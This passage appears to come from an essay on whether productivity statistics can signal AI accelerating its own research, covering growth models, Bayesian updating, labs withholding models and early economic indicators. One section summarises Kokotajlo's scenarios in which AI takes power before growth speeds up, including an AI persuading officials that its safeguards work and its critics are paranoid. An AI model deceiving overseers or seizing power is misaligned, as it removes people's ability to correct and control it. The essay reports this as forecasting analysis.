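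strength ≈ [0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / 3%

The automation rate is the yearly fall in the share of tasks that people do. The 0.5% is how fast people themselves become more productive, and the 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. With the paper's elasticity of σ = 0.3, dividing by (1 − σ) multiplies the automation rate by 1.43. Feedback then reaches the explosive threshold at an automation rate of about 1.75%.

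The rate for private business is just below that threshold, so a small error in it could change the model's long-run forecast from fast but steady growth to explosive growth. It would hardly affect the next few decades, because feedback this close to 1 builds up very slowly. In the model, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

Feedback about twice as strong still takes 40 years from the model's start in 2020 to produce an explosion. People still do some essential tasks during that time, and their slow improvement limits output. If 3% of tasks always required people, growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year. Under the private-business assumptions, the path with these permanent human tasks looks the same as the path to full automation for the next 75 years, so it would be impossible to tell from decades of ordinary growth which path the economy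 was on.

The dates are less reliable than the general pattern. The computer-industry simulation begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run US rate. Jones and Tonetti also call their numbers preliminary. Simulated growth for 2040 was just under 10% in their March draft and 13% in Jones's May slides.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even 13% is too low and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blog post predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as people by about 2030. The elasticity between tasks would then matter much less, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy, which investment can expand. The post is right that the main disagreement is about how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. But the 2030 date relies on extending METR's trend for mostly software tasks to physical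 work, and the post offers little direct evidence for doing so.

### The parameters in dispute

Both sides have feedback in their models, and both get explosive growth if machines eventually do everything. They differ mainly in a few numbers.

| Parameter | Value that favours fast feedback | Value that favours slow feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to AI software research | 1.2 to 1.9 (Ho and Whitfill) | Below 1 (within Tadepalli's range) |
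| Elasticity between tasks | 1 (Davidson and colleagues) | 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) |
| Yearly fall in the share of tasks people do | 4% (computer industry) | 1.7% (private business) |
| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | 2.58 | About 0 |

For the economy as a whole, the speed of automation is probably the most important factor. A low elasticity makes each remaining human task a tighter bottleneck, but Davidson et al. and Jones and Tonetti agree that fast enough automation can overcome this. Inside the labs, the return to research and the need for experiments matter more, because AI may soon do most of the other work there.

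The values that favour fast feedback look more plausible for AI labs than for the economy as a whole. The length of software tasks that AI can complete is doubling every few months, while most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Strong feedback could therefore begin in AI research well before it affects national output.

Data that the labs already have would make some of these numbers much easier to estimate. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration can sustain itself, more than all his other inputs combined. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish three things that national accounts don't contain: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

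## What ordinary productivity figures imply about AI timelines

AI has barely raised measured productivity so far, and many people conclude that transformative AI must be a long way off. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo writes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that he sometimes hears a version of this argument, in which transformative AI must be at least five years away because AI that will soon raise growth a lot should already be raising it at least a little.

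The premise fits US data, since productivity growth is close to its recent average. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how much less likely such ordinary figures would be if the labs' research were speeding up than if it were not.

### Comparing the two probabilities

Bayes' theorem gives the effect of the figures on a forecast:

odds after = odds before × P(ordinary figures if research is accelerating) / P(ordinary figures if it is not)

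Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a forecast of 50% means odds of 1.

Suppose AI labs make up 0.5% of GDP, and a forecaster sees a 50% chance that they have doubled their productivity. The forecaster calls a year ordinary if TFP growth is less than two points above its average. With the noise assumed earlier for the detection thresholds, 97.7% of years are ordinary if nothing has changed. If the labs have doubled their productivity, growth rises by 0.35 points, and 95.1% of years are ordinary. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.973, so an ordinary year lowers the forecast from 50% to 49.3%.

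A second forecaster also starts at 50% but thinks AI research will speed up only after AI has spread through ordinary work. This forecaster expects AI to be adding three percentage points to annual growth by then. If the labs had sped up, only 15.9% of years would look ordinary, so one such year lowers the forecast to 14%.

| What the forecaster expects if research is accelerating | Extra growth | Chance of an ordinary year | Forecast after an ordinary year |
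|---|---|---|---|
| Labs become twice as productive | 0.35 points | 95% | 49% |
| Labs become ten times as productive | 1.15 points | 80% | 45% |
| AI has already spread widely | 3 points | 16% | 14% |

The forecasters in the first and last rows both reason correctly from the same data. They disagree about the order of events, which the productivity figures cannot settle.

Someone who gave the first and last rows equal weight would end up at 36%, with 31 of those 36 points on the path where the labs accelerate before AI spreads. After years of ordinary figures, anyone who still expects transformative AI soon should therefore expect less warning from the economy than before.

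A forecaster could also use the exact growth rate instead of asking only whether it was ordinary. If growth exactly equaled its average, the forecast would fall to 48.5% in the first row and 34% in the second. But these numbers are calculated as if statisticians recorded the labs' whole gain, when they record almost none of the gain in research done in-house.

Direct evidence can easily outweigh such small changes. Suppose METR was four times as likely to report a doubling at Anthropic if research there was accelerating than if it was not. The report would raise a 50% forecast to 80%, and an ordinary year of productivity growth would then lower it by less than half a percentage point. The factor of four is illustrative, and METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

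### Whether growth has to come first

Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both this and faster growth, but the two may require different capabilities and take different amounts of time, so he sees no reason to expect them to coincide.

In several of his scenarios, AI takes over before growth speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction, but would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Designing new products and building factories takes years, while a political or military takeover could be quicker. An AI might not need to seize power if it could persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid. In another scenario, rival superpowers hoard their best AI research, so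 it never reaches the market.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth picked up only around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. It shows that power can shift long before growth does, but not how often that happens.

One good reply is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that to speed up growth, AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and by then it might also be able to do whatever a takeover requires. This is a good answer to the claim that growth must come first, but it doesn't make the opposite order likely. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could come first. To the extent that it might, ordinary productivity figures are still some evidence against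 a nearby point of no return.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a more gradual change. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would have almost as large an effect on the economy. He defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

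The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that even steady progress in AI would have little effect on GDP until AI was close to transforming the economy. Christiano's reply uses a simple model in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output. The table applies this model to an economy where AI output starts at 0.41% of human output, which is also the share of US GDP that OpenAI's and Anthropic's run-rate sales represent.

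| Year | AI output relative to human output, start of year | End of year | Growth in total output due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 11% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 11% | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 300% | 100% |

With ordinary growth added, output slightly more than doubles over years two to five and doubles again in year six, so this path just passes Christiano's test. But growth in the first year stays below the two-point detection threshold, so even on Christiano's account, productivity could look ordinary five years before output doubles in a single year. The lack of a visible effect today is weak evidence against such a path, but ordinary growth two or three years from now would be strong evidence.

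The model simplifies a lot. It counts every dollar of AI output as new output, although some AI services only replace work that people did before. But people and AI may also produce more together than separately, which would make some of the growth come earlier. Christiano thinks this effect alone might be enough to make takeoff clearly slow.

Christiano himself raises the best argument against his view. If half of all AI work went into AI research, progress could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. AI would then make up only a tiny share of output when it began to accelerate its own development. In the same reply, written when AI revenue was still in the billions, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by his definition at 40–50%, up from an earlier 30%. He put most of that probability on cases that only narrowly fail the test.

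He expected AI revenue to help settle the question. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend largely on how people valued speculative investment in AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run-rate of $131 billion a year is still in that lower range.

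### Whether ordinary work changes before research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives the second forecaster in the worked example reasons to expect AI to spread first. In it, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research contributes less to growth than people assume. Private research accounted for about 0.2 points of annual US TFP growth between 1988 and 2022, and they estimate that public research contributed about as much. Together they made up roughly 20% of labour productivity growth, which averaged 1.9% a year. The economy also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth far more than automating research.

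Erdil and Barnett also expect it to happen sooner, because research takes a wide range of skills. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will already have taken over many routine jobs. People would see several waves of disruption before AI transformed the economy. If that is right, ordinary productivity figures are substantial evidence that AI won't transform the economy soon.

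Their argument about which kind of automation is worth more is stronger than their argument about which will come first. They also test the argument about worth by assuming that research causes all TFP growth. Even then, 1% more research spending raises output by about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for 1% more labour. But the labs could automate their own research first even if automating other work were worth more. Unlike medical scientists who handle tissue samples, AI researchers work mostly on computers, so medical science is a poor guide to how soon AI could do their jobs.

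Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating AI research would lead to rapid progress for a separate reason: researchers need computing power for experiments. They calculate that a software-driven acceleration would fizzle out before algorithms became ten times as efficient if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power were 0.7, as one study found for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They also point out that earlier automation of programming had not dramatically sped up science.

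Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that extra research labour has already made the labs about twice as fast without them running short of computing power. He says this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but that computing power could still become a limit later.

The ceiling formula used earlier for infinite software shows which views a doubling excludes. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in research and computing power is fixed. With unlimited labour, the most that research can speed up is

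2^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.3 the ceiling is about 1.3 times, so a doubling would be impossible. At 0.5 it is exactly two times, and at Erdil and Barnett's 0.7 it is about five times. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore evidence against the lowest elasticities but fits theirs comfortably.

Even that is not a clean test, because Anthropic was adding computing power the whole time. Davidson also attributes part of the recent speedup to AI progress having become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. He concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards is far from inevitable. The evidence from Anthropic therefore counts more against the claim that ordinary work must change first than against the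 claim that research will hit a bottleneck.

### Traces that labs cannot avoid leaving

Labs can make a great deal of progress without affecting productivity statistics, but they still have to spend money on chips to train models, buildings to house the chips and electricity to run them. That money has to come from customers, investors or a government.

Those payments are already visible in data-centre investment and in the labs' fast-growing sales. Any forecaster could tell that a lot was happening in AI in 2026, even though TFP looked ordinary.

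Some of the traces are easier to hide than others. OpenAI's losses show that a lab can spend far more than it earns for as long as investors will fund it. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government partners with a technology company and takes over the country's main computing centres. Such a project might have no sales, but it would still need chips and power, and other users would notice losing them.

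However, spending is a poor measure of the speed of research. Two labs that buy the same number of chips look alike in investment data, even if one makes twice as much progress with them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would barely affect spending until the lab bought more chips or customers bought more of its services. If labs stopped buying chips, that would cast doubt on a forecast of rapid progress. Heavy spending is weaker evidence for such a forecast, because labs would also spend heavily if they merely hoped for rapid progress.

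### If labs keep their best models to themselves

The link between lab research and national statistics would weaken further if labs stopped releasing their best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones and are struggling to make them safe enough to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills about them. Some staff want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new models.

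Outsiders can't check how large the gap is, but some evidence for it is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

Keeping a model internal could even lower measured output. Suppose a lab uses $2 billion worth of computing to serve customers, who pay $3 billion, and then moves that computing to its own research. BEA values in-house research at cost, so it would record about $2 billion of research in place of $3 billion of sales. The lab's recorded output would fall by about $1 billion with the same chips and staff, so its productivity would appear to fall even if its research were moving faster than ever. Customers would also lose whatever the service had added to their own output beyond its price.

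The cost of training the model would count as investment either way, so GDP would not reveal whether the lab had released it.

A lab would struggle to keep this up for long, because it needs customers to help pay for its computing. Mills describes a possible compromise in which labs use their best models in products for science, mathematics or office work, but don't give customers general access to the models. Labs would still make sales, and customers' productivity could still rise, though probably by less than with a full release.

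Both companies suggest that safety concerns could slow them down. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could delay releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. A delayed release would hide progress from the statistics, while a pause in training would reduce the progress itself. Productivity would look ordinary in both cases, so a forecaster would need other evidence to tell them apart.

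### Indicators that respond sooner than TFP

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 US economic series and rates each one as evidence for or against explosive growth. Three of the series come from a list of six that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021, when he concluded that such growth was not near.

For each series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates the likely range of values if the series had stayed at its 2010 level, and compares the latest one-year average with that range. An average in the top 20% counts as mild evidence of transformation, one in the top 5% as strong evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence.

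| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computers and related equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
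| Contradictory | None |

The supply-chain measures show how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than workers, including at every supplier. They would reach 100% if machines could make more machines without human labour. One covers electronics and the other covers whichever industry has the highest share, and neither is rising.

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the 12 series reached at least the mild category, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But several of the series overlap, which makes this weaker evidence than it seems. Both series with strong ratings had also been rising for years before modern AI. The lab deliberately compares them with their 2010 level so that persistent trends count as evidence, and a continuing trend is therefore enough to produce a strong rating. But these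 trends would probably have continued without a transformation, so by Bayes' theorem they should change a forecast only slightly.

Real interest rates could respond particularly early. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has changed its tracker's rating for real interest rates from neutral to mild. Expectations about AI may have contributed, but government borrowing and the data-centre boom can also push rates up. Investors also cannot act on progress that labs keep secret.

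The tracker would be slow to show changes in research inside the labs, because its designers chose to follow direct economic effects and left out more speculative early signs. They also had to leave out one of Nordhaus's six indicators, the productivity growth that official accounts miss, because nobody publishes regular estimates of it. That indicator would be especially useful here, and the lab plans to add an estimate from its own research.

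Forecasters can get earlier signs by combining parts of the tracker with other published data.

| Indicator | Why it could move before TFP | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' combined sales | Customers pay before their own productivity rises | Models that labs keep for themselves |
| Data-centre investment | Labs need chips before they can train or sell models | How much progress each chip produces |
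| Electricity generation | Data centres draw power as soon as they run | More efficient chips, and demand from other users |
| Labs' market value | Investors pay for profits they expect later | Secret progress, and investors' mistakes |
| Capability tests | Testers can try a model as soon as it comes out | Unreleased models, and work that is hard to score |

Kokotajlo calls the market value of leading AI projects a significantly better measure than GDP for his purposes. Market value responds quickly, but it also reflects investors' enthusiasm and their guesses about which company will win.

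Capability tests are the closest of these to the research itself. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, their times would understate how hard those tasks are, and the measured doubling time of METR's time horizons could be wrong. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers only public models, so it would miss a lab that pulled ahead in private.

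Data from inside the labs would be more informative than any of these. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of measures, several of which labs could report fairly easily. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of staff. It should rise as AI takes over researchers' work, though it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Another is how a lab divides its computing power among uses, which could reveal a shift from serving customers to internal research. A third is the number of researchers. A lab that made faster progress with fewer researchers would probably be automating their work, but a growing lab might automate a great deal and still hire more.

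Chan and colleagues think outsiders could already estimate the number of researchers and the division of computing power from public sources. They suggest that governments collect figures on the capital share confidentially and perhaps combine them into industry totals. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster, and this approach might also address that concern.
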